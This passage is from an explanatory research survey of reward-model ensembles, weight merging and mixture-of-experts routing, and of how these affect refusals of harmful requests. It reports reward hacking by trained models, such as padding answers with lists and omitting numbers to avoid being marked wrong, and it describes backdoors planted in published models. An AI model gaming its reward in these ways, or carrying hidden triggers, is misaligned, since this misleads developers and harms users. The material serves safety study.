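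Eisenstein and colleagues also identified five reward hacks that no ensemble prevented. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about half, compared with only 8% in the preference data. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied more from the source. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. All the reward models in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements.

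Scores alone cannot expose an error that every reward model shares. Suppose every model adds 3 points to any answer in list format. A list that deserves 5 then gets 8 from every model, and so does a non-list answer that deserves 8. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves more generally that raising an answer's true quality by some amount and lowering every model's error by the same amount leaves all the scores, and therefore all the disagreement, unchanged. Finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer.

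A larger search makes a shared error more harmful. For n candidate answers, and if extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overestimate of the winner's quality, apart from any constant offset, is at most

√(2 × v × ln n)

where v is the variance of the error in the members' mean score. Going from 2 candidates to 16 doubles this limit. Adding members reduces v only to the extent that their errors are independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for training. As a biased ensemble grows, the language model converges to the one that the shared bias favours.

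Afrin and Shihab also compared rules on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and 44 of the problems got at least one correct answer. Selecting by the mean of five judges' scores found a correct answer to 12 problems, selecting by the minimum found 13, and selecting by the best single judge's score found 9. Differences this small could easily be chance. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges did better than one by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8.

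Some researchers still favour the minimum. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) argues that the minimum accounts for the members' uncertainty better than the mean does, and reduces the computing resources needed by using one shared model with several heads. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the minimum in a method that trains language models on preferences without a separate reward model. Another form of caution, keeping a language model close to its starting point during a first stage of training, can increase reward hacking in a later stage, according to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026).

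### Merging weights

Merging starts from several models that developers have *fine-tuned*, meaning trained further, from the same base model. Each model's fine-tuning has changed each of the base model's weights by some amount. In plain averaging, the merged model gets the average of these changes:

merged weight = base weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ) / n

If three models changed a weight by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.25, averaging gives a change of about +0.017, which leaves the weight close to its value in the base model even though each model moved it by at least 0.1. If only one of ten models changed a weight, averaging would shrink that change to a tenth of its size.

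*TIES-merging*, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TIES-Merging*, is a popular alternative that reduces this cancelling-out. It has three steps:

1. **Trim.** For each model, keep only the largest changes, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes separately, and choose the sign with the larger total.
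3. **Merge.** Average the changes that have the chosen sign and discard the others.

If all three changes in the example survive trimming, the positive total is 0.3 and the negative total is 0.25. The method therefore discards −0.25 and averages +0.2 and +0.1, giving a merged change of +0.15.

TIES-merging elects the sign whose changes have the larger total size, even if fewer models share it. If the third model's change had been −0.35, it would have outweighed the other two, and the merged change would have been −0.35. Trimming could also have reversed the result by removing the +0.1, which would have reduced the positive total to 0.2 and made the merged change −0.25. TIES-merging therefore preserves a minority's change only if it is large enough.

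On one set of language tasks, Yadav and colleagues' separate fine-tuned models scored 88.8 on average. Merging them by plain averaging gave a score of 59.6, while TIES-merging gave 74.4, recovering about half of what plain averaging lost.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance for safety. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small Google model to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and another to refuse harmful requests. The first graded 77% of prompts correctly, and the second refused 88% of disguised harmful requests. They then merged the two copies with each of four common methods. The merged models still refused between 81% and 85% of the disguised requests, but they graded only between 0.6% and 12.9% of prompts correctly.

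The two sets of changes were almost at right angles to each other rather than directly opposed, but the refusal changes were four to five times larger in every layer and determined the sign in 73.5% of sign conflicts. This was partly because the refusal model had trained on about 29 times as many examples. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on as many examples as the grading model, accuracy under three of the four methods still did not exceed 10.5%. Under the fourth, accuracy reached 20%, but the refusal rate dropped to 29%.

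All these accuracies are below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the merged models often gave no grade at all. If so, they may have kept some ability to recognise harm that did not appear in their answers. The experiment also covers only one small model and one pair of skills.

### Whether merging removes safety behaviour

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, merged chat models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests with models specialised in mathematics or programming. They then measured how many harmful requests each model complied with:

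| Model | Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 21.5% | 54.8% |
| Mathematics model | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| Programming model | 61.3% | not used |
| Merged by adding scaled changes | 32.0% | 55.8% |
| Merged by TIES-merging | 41.3% | 62.0% |
| Merged by LED-Merging | 20.8% | 16.0% |

With Llama-3, the two standard methods gave results between those of the safest and least safe source models, as averaging might suggest. With Mistral, TIES-merging produced a model that complied more often than either source model. LED-Merging, the paper's proposed method, identifies the weights most important to each skill and keeps different models from changing the same ones. It avoided the loss of safety in both cases.

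Merging also damaged a skill that two of the source models shared. The Llama-3 chat and mathematics models each solved about 80% of a set of school mathematics problems, but none of the three-way merges solved more than about 53%.

More recent evidence suggests that the outcome depends largely on what the developer merges. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested 120 merged models on ordinary harmful requests. Adding a mathematics skill did not weaken refusals in two base models that already refused most such requests, but it weakened them in a third that refused only about half. Adding changes from a model trained not to refuse made all three comply more often. The four merging methods gave nearly the same results.

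A developer can also weaken refusals by averaging a chat model with its base model, which has had no safety training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base model's level as the base model's share increased. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tries to protect safety behaviour by comparing each layer of a fine-tuned model with a direction in weight space associated with safety. It merges only the layers that have moved away from that direction with those of a safe model.

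### Diluting a planted fault

Sometimes a developer wants a minority's contribution to disappear. An attacker can publish a model with a hidden fault, or *backdoor*, that makes it misbehave only when an input contains a certain trigger. If only one of the models being combined has the backdoor, averaging their weights shrinks the weight changes that produce it.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested weight averaging on text classifiers. On a sentiment task, five models with planted faults gave the attacker's chosen answer 95% of the time on average when the input contained a trigger. Averaging one faulty model with a clean one lowered the rate, though in one case only from 98% to 66%. Averaging all five, each with a different fault, with the clean model lowered the average rate to 23%. The clean model alone gave the same wrong answers 18% of the time, so little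 of the planted effect remained. Accuracy on normal inputs did not fall. *BadJudge* (2025) reports that equal-weight merging also weakens faults in models that judge other models' answers.

This defence isn't reliable against attackers who expect merging. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) found that a fault planted for one task can spread to the merged model's other tasks, and affect them more than it affected the separate models. Even when dilution works, it can also weaken a useful skill that only one model has.

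### Why nobody can question the members of a merged model

An engineer who averages predictions can still check which member disagreed, but a merged model produces only one prediction. In the example, the merged weights would change by the same +0.15 whether two models agreed exactly or one of three moved strongly the other way.

Merging models by averaging their weights is different from averaging their predictions. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and the result by a second. A copy with weights 1 and 1 returns its input unchanged, and so does a copy with weights −1 and −1. Averaging their predictions also returns the input, but averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged network always returns zero. Developers reduce this risk by merging models fine-tuned from the same base, but the merged model can still give an answer that none of its sources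 would have given.

The same trade-off applies to reward models. Hahami and colleagues note that averaging their weights can make the scores more robust, but loses the spread of scores needed to take the minimum or penalize variance. A developer who has kept the source models can run them separately on a doubtful input, using as much computation as a full ensemble. But the merged model provides no measure of their disagreement to help the developer identify such inputs.

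## How a mixture-of-experts router chooses what to compute

Merging loses information while developers are building a model. An MoE model keeps all its experts, but in each MoE layer a router chooses which ones run for each token. Most don't run, so an answer may lack something the model has learned.

### One layer, step by step

An LLM represents each token as a vector, which its layers update one after another using information from the surrounding text. In Kimi K3 this vector has 7,168 numbers, and Kimi lists 93 layers, all but one of which are MoE layers. When a token's vector x reaches an MoE layer with n experts, five things happen:

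1. The router multiplies x by a set of learned weights, which gives a score for every expert, s₁ to sₙ.
2. A function called *softmax* converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Expert i gets the weight gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).
3. The layer selects the k experts with the highest weights. This is *top-k routing*.
4. The layer divides each selected weight by G, the total of the selected weights, so that they add up to 1 again. This is *renormalisation*.
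5. The selected experts process x, and the layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs to x.

If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the whole calculation is

new x = x + Σ (gᵢ / G) × Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

This is equivalent to the formula that *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives for most current designs. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a version without renormalisation, in which the selected weights add up to less than 1.

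Many models also have *shared experts*, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores. The layer adds their outputs to the sum. In the larger model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each MoE layer has one shared expert and 384 others, six of which run for each token.

*GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which Kimi K3 departs from the five steps. The model's router converts each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, instead of using softmax. It then adds a correction to each expert's number and selects the 16 experts with the highest totals, but it leaves the corrections out when it calculates the weights. The selected experts receive the vector compressed to 3,584 numbers, while two shared experts receive the full vector.

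### Selection comes before computation

The router's scores depend only on x, so the layer selects experts before any of them runs. Large models spread their experts over many processors and send a token's vector only to the processors that hold its selected experts. An unselected expert receives no input, so it produces no output that could influence the selection.

In the original MoE design of 1991, according to Li's survey, all the experts usually ran and the router only set their weights. An expert with a low weight could still affect the result if its output was strong enough. Developers later adopted top-k routing, which prevents unselected experts from affecting the result, so that they could add experts without increasing the computation for each token.

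The first three MoE layers of the DeepSeek-V4 models choose experts without using the context. A fixed formula assigns experts based on the token's ID in the vocabulary, so the word "bomb" would go to the same experts in a question about explosives as in one about bath products. Later layers use learned scores, which can reflect the context.

### A toy case

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a layer uses top-2 routing, and each expert's output can be summarised by how far it pushes the model towards refusing a request. A positive number means a push towards refusing, and a negative number means a push towards complying.

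| Expert | Router weight | Push towards refusing | Effect if all experts run | Effect under top-2 routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.1 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.12 | +2.0 | +0.24 | not computed |
| All others | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | not computed |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.20 | −0.06 |

The layer would push towards refusing if every expert ran, but under top-2 routing it pushes slightly towards complying, because only A and B run. Renormalisation redistributes the other experts' weight to these two, raising A's from 0.40 to 0.62 and B's from 0.25 to 0.38. Without renormalisation the total would be −0.04, which is still towards complying.

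If expert C's push were +200 instead of +2.0, the total with all experts running would rise to about +24, but the total under top-2 routing would still be −0.06. With C's push at +2.0, raising k to three would change the routed total to +0.26. This is higher than the total with every expert running, because renormalisation would also raise C's weight.

A real expert outputs a vector of thousands of numbers, and later layers process the result in ways a single sum cannot capture. The toy case also assumes that one expert supplies nearly all the push towards refusing.

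### Keeping the experts equally busy

Left to itself, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes two costs of this: the popular experts become bottlenecks, and the others get too little training. Developers therefore add pressure to spread the tokens more evenly, which is called *load balancing*. One common method adds a penalty to the training loss:

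balancing penalty = λ × n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here fᵢ is the share of a batch's tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is that expert's average router weight over the batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and top-1 routing, the penalty is λ if the experts share the tokens and weight equally, and approaches 4λ if one expert gets nearly all of both. If λ is too large, the router may send tokens to less suitable experts to even out the load.

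A newer method adds a number to each expert's score before selection. After each batch, the training program lowers this number for overused experts and raises it for underused ones. Kimi K3's router also corrects scores before selection, but it calculates the allocation directly from the distribution of router scores instead of adjusting it by trial and error. The DeepSeek-V4 models combine the newer method with a very small balancing penalty.

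Such a correction can decide whether a warning appears. In the toy case, adding 0.14 to C's weight for selection only would put it ahead of B, by 0.26 to 0.25. Experts A and C would then run with their original weights, renormalised, and the total would be +0.38 instead of −0.06. The correction would depend on how often C had been used on other text, not on whether this request is dangerous.

Balancing can also make experts less specialised. Lasy and colleagues point out that a small batch may contain text on only a few subjects. If a batch were all chemistry, the penalty would push the router to spread chemistry over all the experts. Balancing over a larger, more varied batch reduces this pressure. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained this way. Its developers chose the method for its flexibility, although balancing within each text had given slightly better results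 in short trials.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove a related result for a simplified router in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. A balancing penalty leads the router to disregard any component that all the tokens' vectors share, because that component pushes all the tokens towards the same experts. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained with a penalty, but not in a model balanced by score corrections. If a dangerous passage shifted all its tokens' vectors in the same direction, a router trained with a penalty might respond only weakly to the shift. The selected experts would still receive the shift as part of x.

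### Full experts and dropped tokens

Older MoE systems often limited how many tokens each expert could process in a batch. With a *capacity factor* of 1.5, for example, an expert accepted up to 1.5 times its equal share. Tokens over the limit skipped the expert and continued to the next layer without that expert's change to x. A token could therefore miss an expert that the router had selected for it, only because other tokens in the batch had already filled that expert's capacity.

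Many developers now avoid dropping tokens. Nvidia's training software processes every token by default and offers dropping as an option (*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, 2026). Mellum2's developers also dropped no tokens. Their training steps were at first about 15% slower than with a capacity factor of 1.5, but the gap shrank as the router learned to balance the load.

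Some very large training runs still limit how many tokens each expert can process, because equal loads are easier to schedule. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) tested what to do with tokens over the limit in models with more than 250 billion parameters. Sending them to similar experts with free capacity gave worse results than dropping them, apparently because the diverted tokens interfered with what those experts had specialised in. A dropped token skips only the expert that is full, and is still processed by its other selected experts and the shared experts.

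### Little feedback about unselected experts

An expert learns only from tokens that reach it. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, express this as

expected number of updates = T × p

where T is the number of training steps and p is the probability that the router selects the expert. In Kimi K3, an equal share would be 16 selections in every 896, or about one token in 56. An expert that ran for only one token in 10,000 would learn from about 180 times fewer tokens. If it deals with a rare danger, it may be poorly trained for the one case where it matters. Still, He and colleagues conclude that rarely used experts hold knowledge the model needs, since removing the least-used quarter of experts cost more than 10% of performance.

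How unevenly a model uses its experts depends on the model and the text. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) recorded which experts a 35-billion-parameter model selected on about 500,000 tokens each of encyclopedia prose and program code. Almost every expert ran at least once, but the busier half of the experts in each layer received 89% of the router weight on prose and 81% on code. An expert that is nearly idle on one kind of text can therefore still be active on others.

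The router also gets little feedback, because the training loss depends on the experts that ran and gives no direct information on whether others would have done better. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They took chains of reasoning verified as correct and replaced the experts selected for individual tokens with other sets of the same size. Then they compared the probabilities the model gave to the actual next token.

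When the model was confident, the router usually selected good experts. On uncertain tokens, which matter most in hard reasoning, the router's scores barely predicted which experts would do best, and other sets of experts would have done better than the one it selected. This pattern held in all four models tested. The experiment covered reasoning, not warnings, and it identified the better sets using the correct next token, which a working system does not have.

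Unusual text may also make the selection less reliable. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens of ordinary passages, the highest router weight tended to fall, so the weights were closer to equal. A small difference in score can then decide which experts run. However, scrambled text is only a rough stand-in for an unfamiliar danger.

### Whether experts specialise

Expert C in the toy case specialises in refusing. Researchers disagree about whether experts in real models specialise in anything people would recognise.

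There is clear evidence that experts specialise to some extent. In the comparison of prose and code, the 64 busiest experts for each overlapped by 16%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used an automated method to describe hundreds of experts and concluded that they specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also argues for narrow specialisation. It splits a layer's output into interpretable features, such as one for the names of sailing knots, and traces each feature to the experts that produce it. The sets of features that different experts dominate hardly overlap.

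Wang and colleagues doubt that such patterns amount to expertise. The router only multiplies x by fixed weights, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores, whatever the experts are good at. Tokens with very different vectors can also go to the same experts. They think specialisation comes from how the model arranges its vectors, which nobody understands well.

Researchers fed three MoE models 60 other models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems and noted which experts handled 80% of the tokens. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to different problems. The subject matter therefore predicted the experts no better than the writing model's style did.

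They also found that in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading them. The selections diverged once the model began to write its answer. An engineer looking for an expert that responds to dangerous requests could therefore miss it by checking only which experts activate while the model reads the request.

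Lasy and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that experts do specialise, but each in several unrelated things. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, and sorted these features by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert handled only one subject, all 20 would fall in the same group. On average, each expert's features spanned 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a smaller model, compared with about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. One expert, for example, responded both to a type of C++ instruction and to herbs and spices.

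They suggest that such combinations are efficient because subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. If so, an expert that contributes to refusals probably has many other functions. Lasy and colleagues make this point about earlier experiments in which switching off a few experts changed whether a model refused. Those experiments show that the experts take part in refusals, but not that refusing is their only role.

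Lasy and colleagues disagree with Herbst and colleagues partly about how to test a description of an expert. In both studies, a language model read the description and predicted whether the expert would be active. Herbst and colleagues reported F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) above 0.8 for most experts, but the expert was active in half of their test examples, so always answering "active" would have scored 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used tests in which the expert was active in only 15% of examples, where always answering "active" scores 0.26. On gpt-oss-20b, Herbst and colleagues' method then scored 0.38 and Lasy and colleagues' method scored 0.49, so even the better descriptions leave much of the router's behaviour unexplained.

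Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied individual neurons, the small units that make up each expert. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the output on several kinds of text, including chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each kind, they selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer.

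The neurons selected for two samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 58–74% across the six models tested, compared with 15–24% for different kinds of text and about 6% by chance. The specialised neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects. On average, 13–23% of experts held a disproportionate number of a given subject's neurons. These experts contained 66–83% of the neurons that were important only for that subject, and the router sent them more text on that subject.

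These results explain how both sides can be partly right, since a subject can have its own neurons and favoured experts even though no expert is dedicated to it. They are also the most direct evidence that part of an expert could respond to danger while the rest does something else, but the tests did not include harmful requests. The method also counts a neuron's contribution only on tokens for which the router selected its expert, so it cannot detect a warning that an unselected expert would have produced.

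### What a "minority expert" could be

An expert outputs a vector for one token in one layer, not a judgment of the whole request, and experts don't vote against each other's outputs. In the toy case, the router left out C because C's weight was too low, even though the outputs of A and B were nearly neutral on refusing.

The term can still describe an expert that the router leaves out, or gives little weight, but that would move the answer towards a warning if it ran. Identifying such an expert means running the model with and without it and comparing the results. The comparison applies only to a particular token in its context, since the same expert may be processing text about spices a sentence later. A developer therefore could not simply give the expert a permanent veto, because forcing it to run on every token would add its output to a lot of text where it has no use.

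Leaving out one expert also doesn't necessarily lose the warning. The layer adds its output to x instead of replacing x, so anything earlier layers detected can still reach later ones. Shared experts process every token. Other tokens in the request may activate the missing expert, and later layers select experts separately. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites evidence that a model's functions arise from many experts working together across layers.

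The MoE layers do not have independent chances of running an expert that supplies the warning, because each layer works on the vector that the previous layers produced. A request whose vector resembles that of a harmless one may therefore get the wrong experts in layer after layer. If the chances were independent and each was 5%, at least one of Kimi K3's 92 MoE layers would run an expert that supplied the warning 99% of the time. The same review cites work in which deactivating individual experts reliably changed a model's behaviour, so other experts do not always make up for a missing one.

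## What happens to refusals when experts are skipped, pruned or rerouted

After training an MoE model, developers often change which experts it runs. They skip some of the selected experts to get answers faster, or delete experts to save memory. Fine-tuning also shifts the router's choices, usually unintentionally. Each of these changes can weaken an important behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, while average test scores barely change.

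*MESA*, a 2026 proposal for spreading safety behaviour over more experts, points out that refusal in an MoE model can depend on only a few of them. Average test scores hide the loss of refusals because refusals make up little or none of the test. If they were 1% of a test's cases and a model lost half of them, its score would drop by half a percentage point. A test of general knowledge contains no harmful requests, so its score may not drop at all.

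### Skipping experts to save time

Running fewer of the selected experts is faster because the computer reads fewer weights from memory to generate each token. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier recommendation to start by keeping about two thirds of the selected experts, which had preserved 98.8% of accuracy on average. They tested whether this setting also preserves refusals.

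Nine open-weight models received 472 harmful requests, both on their own and inside prompts meant to prevent a refusal. An automated judge labelled each answer safe or harmful. The table shows how often seven of the models complied under a prompt that discourages refusal. The third column shows whether each model renormalises the weights of the experts that run.

| Model | Experts run | Renormalises | Complied with all selected experts | Change with fewer, in points |
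|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | no | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | no | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | no | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite | 4 of 6 | yes | 41.7% | +0.8 (not significant) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 4 | yes | 6.6% | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | yes | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight | 4 of 6 | yes | 86.9% | −5.3 |

Three models became less safe and two became safer. In the two models missing from the table, compliance rose significantly only when the researchers skipped more experts. Rerunning the unmodified models with the requests in a different order changed compliance by at most 2.75 points, so the three increases are too large to be noise from request order.

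An operator who checked only accuracy would have noticed little, because no model with accuracy results lost more than 1.8 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. A test of unnecessary refusals would also have been misleading. The share of safe requests that Qwen1.5-MoE refused fell from 24.0% to 18.8% after the change, which looks like an improvement.

Even the average rate of harmful answers can hide changes in individual answers. When Qwen1.5-MoE received the requests plainly, it complied with 7.6% of them with or without expert skipping. But with skipping, 14 answers changed from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe, while rerunning the unmodified model changed only nine labels. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* found the same pattern in models compressed by storing their weights less precisely. Up to 21% of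 answers flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall bias scores stayed the same.

The size of the increase also depends on who judges the answers. Two people labelled 587 answers from two of the models without knowing which setting had produced each one. They put the increase for Qwen1.5-MoE at 13.6 points if only clearly harmful answers count, and 17.0 points if partial compliance counts too. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the figures were 2.5 points, which could be chance, and 4.7 points. The effect is therefore well established for Qwen1.5-MoE and smaller for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The OLMoE result comes only from automated judges.

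### Missing experts or weaker ones

Qwen1.5-MoE is the only model for which the evidence indicates that the skipped experts produced the refusals, like expert C in the previous section's toy case.

Skipping removes the outputs of the selected experts with the lowest weights. If the model does not renormalise the remaining weights, the total weight also falls. For example, if four experts have weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, skipping the last one lowers the total from 0.70 to 0.62, and the layer adds a smaller sum to the token's vector.

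Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Reducing the total weight alone raised compliance in all three affected models. Removing experts while restoring the total weight raised compliance only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In the other two models, refusals apparently weakened because the routed experts as a group contributed less, not because a particular expert was missing.

This fits the pattern across models. All five models that do not renormalise complied more often at some level of skipping. Of the four that renormalise, only Qwen3-30B complied more often, and only when it ran two of its eight experts and its accuracy collapsed. Comparing the nine models cannot establish a cause, because they differ in many other ways, but the separate tests within each model can, because they are experiments.

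A general loss of ability does not explain the result either. A version of Qwen1.5-MoE with less precise weights lost more accuracy than the version with skipped experts, yet it complied 8.5 points less often than the original.

### Running every selected expert at the start

Most of the damage happens by the first token of the answer. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE answers that turned harmful, 92 differed from the original answer at the first token. Skipping experts only for the prompt and the first token reproduced 91% of the increase in harmful answers in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE.

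The repair, SafeStart, runs all the selected experts for the prompt and the first eight generated tokens, then switches to the smaller set. It brought the change in compliance to −0.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, +0.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and +1.3 for OLMoE. Because most generated tokens come after the first eight, the method kept at least 85% of the generation speedup when the model generated 8 or 32 answers at once.

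The researchers then fixed every setting and tried 889 new requests:

| Model | Change with skipping throughout | Change with SafeStart |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +21.4 points | +0.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +5.8 points | +2.6 points |
| OLMoE | +10.3 points | +0.8 points |

For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SafeStart removed only about half of the increase. Its effect also depends on the kind of prompt. With a different kind, Ling-lite complied 6.8 points more often when it skipped experts throughout than when it skipped none, and 12.5 points more often with SafeStart.

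Some operators have little reason to skip experts because they generate many answers at once. Different answers need different experts, so the computer has to read nearly every expert's weights anyway. At 128 simultaneous answers, skipping made four of the six timed models at most 5% faster.

### Fine-tuning shifts the router

Skipping keeps the router's highest-scoring experts, but fine-tuning can change which experts those are. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, call this *safety routing drift* when it affects harmful requests. They measure it as the KL divergence between the router weights before and after fine-tuning:

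drift = p₁ × ln(p₁ / q₁) + … + pₙ × ln(pₙ / qₙ)

Here pᵢ is the weight of expert i before fine-tuning and qᵢ is its weight afterwards. The researchers compute the drift at the last token of a harmful request. It is zero if the weights have not changed.

The size of the drift does not reliably indicate whether different experts run. Suppose a layer with top-2 routing gives four experts weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.11. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.40, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.11, the drift is only 0.0004, but the third expert now runs instead of the second. If it instead changes them to 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, the drift is 0.09, but the same two experts run.

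Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 5,500 harmless examples of instructions and answers. In separate runs, they used dialogue summaries with some harmful examples mixed in. The drift increased during training in both kinds of run, as did the *harmfulness score*, the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. Both rose much more when the data included harmful examples.

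Drift and harmfulness were strongly correlated, but this does not show that one caused the other. Fine-tuning changes many things in a model at once, and any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate.

SafeMoE, the researchers' defence, is a better test because it acts on the drift. At intervals during fine-tuning, extra training steps pull the router weights for 100 harmful instructions back towards their original values. Fine-tuning on the mixed summaries raised OLMoE's harmfulness score from 0 to 62 without SafeMoE, but only to 5 with it. The summarisation score was 48.9 with SafeMoE and 49.3 without it, and training took about 2% longer.

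The defence was less complete on a task that involved writing database queries, where it cut OLMoE's score from 64 to 17. In five larger models that the researchers fine-tuned only on harmful examples, scores between 67 and 84 fell to between 2 and 8.

These results show that the penalty protects refusals, but it is less clear that routing is the reason. A router's scores depend on the vector that earlier layers produce, so training that restores the scores may also restore how those layers represent a harmful request. Either change could bring the refusals back.

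### Refusals that depend on a detour

Routing can also make a model look safer than it is. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that ordinary safety training can teach the router to avoid the experts that help produce harmful answers, without correcting those experts.

Researchers trained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse three kinds of disguised harmful request. The share of harmless responses rose from between 10% and 47%, depending on the disguise, to at least 99%. When the trained model processed the prompts with the original model's routing, the share fell to between 54% and 61%. Much, but not all, of the improvement therefore depended on the new routes, since the share was still higher than before training.

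Their alternative, RASA, has two alternating steps:

1. Freeze the router and train only the experts that run more often on disguised requests the model answers than on plain versions it refuses. These are about 10–15% of the experts in each layer.
2. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat a disguised request like its plain version.

A RASA-trained model still gave harmless responses to 94–96% of the disguised requests when it used the original routing. To test whether the trained experts were responsible, Liang and colleagues put them into the original model and changed nothing else. Harmless responses rose from 10% to 74%, which is direct evidence that changing those experts causes much of the improvement.

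Another of their tests is less informative. Undoing the changes to the selected experts cut the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while undoing them in an equal number of random experts cut it only to 92%. RASA trains only the experts it selects, so most of the random ones probably had few changes to undo.

RASA also makes models refuse more safe requests. After training against all three disguises, Qwen3-30B refused 24% of safe but sensitive-sounding requests, up from 5%. Training all the weights led to refusal rates between 50% and 97%.

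In the same comparison, OLMoE with SafeMoE gave harmless responses to between 18% and 53% of the disguised requests, only slightly more than the unmodified model. This is consistent with the earlier results, because SafeMoE is designed to keep a model's original routing, and the unmodified OLMoE complied with most of these requests.

### Deleting experts that look unimportant

Unlike skipping, which an operator can undo, *pruning* deletes experts from the model, so the developer must decide in advance which ones the model can do without. Developers usually do this by running the model on sample text, called *calibration text*, and scoring every expert.

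A method called REAP, which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues introduced in *REAP the Experts* (2025), uses this score:

importance = average of (router weight × size of the expert's output)

REAP scores each expert by averaging over only the calibration tokens that reach it, so a rarely used expert can still score high if it has a large effect when it runs. An expert that no calibration token reaches scores zero, and REAP deletes it first.

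In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) used REAP to delete a quarter or half of the experts in every layer of four models. The calibration text was English, Lithuanian or an equal mix. They then asked the pruned models the same 900 four-choice reading-comprehension questions in both languages.

Deleting a quarter of the experts, chosen using English text, led to a median loss of 1.7 percentage points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B lost one point in English, ending at 93.3%, but fell from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, which is no better than guessing. Someone testing only in English would have concluded that pruning did almost no harm.

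Calibrating on Lithuanian text improved Lithuanian accuracy by 25.5 points, averaged over both pruning levels. It did not significantly reduce English comprehension in any of the 16 comparisons, though the models became slightly worse at predicting English text. The equal mix gave almost as large an improvement, 22.5 points.

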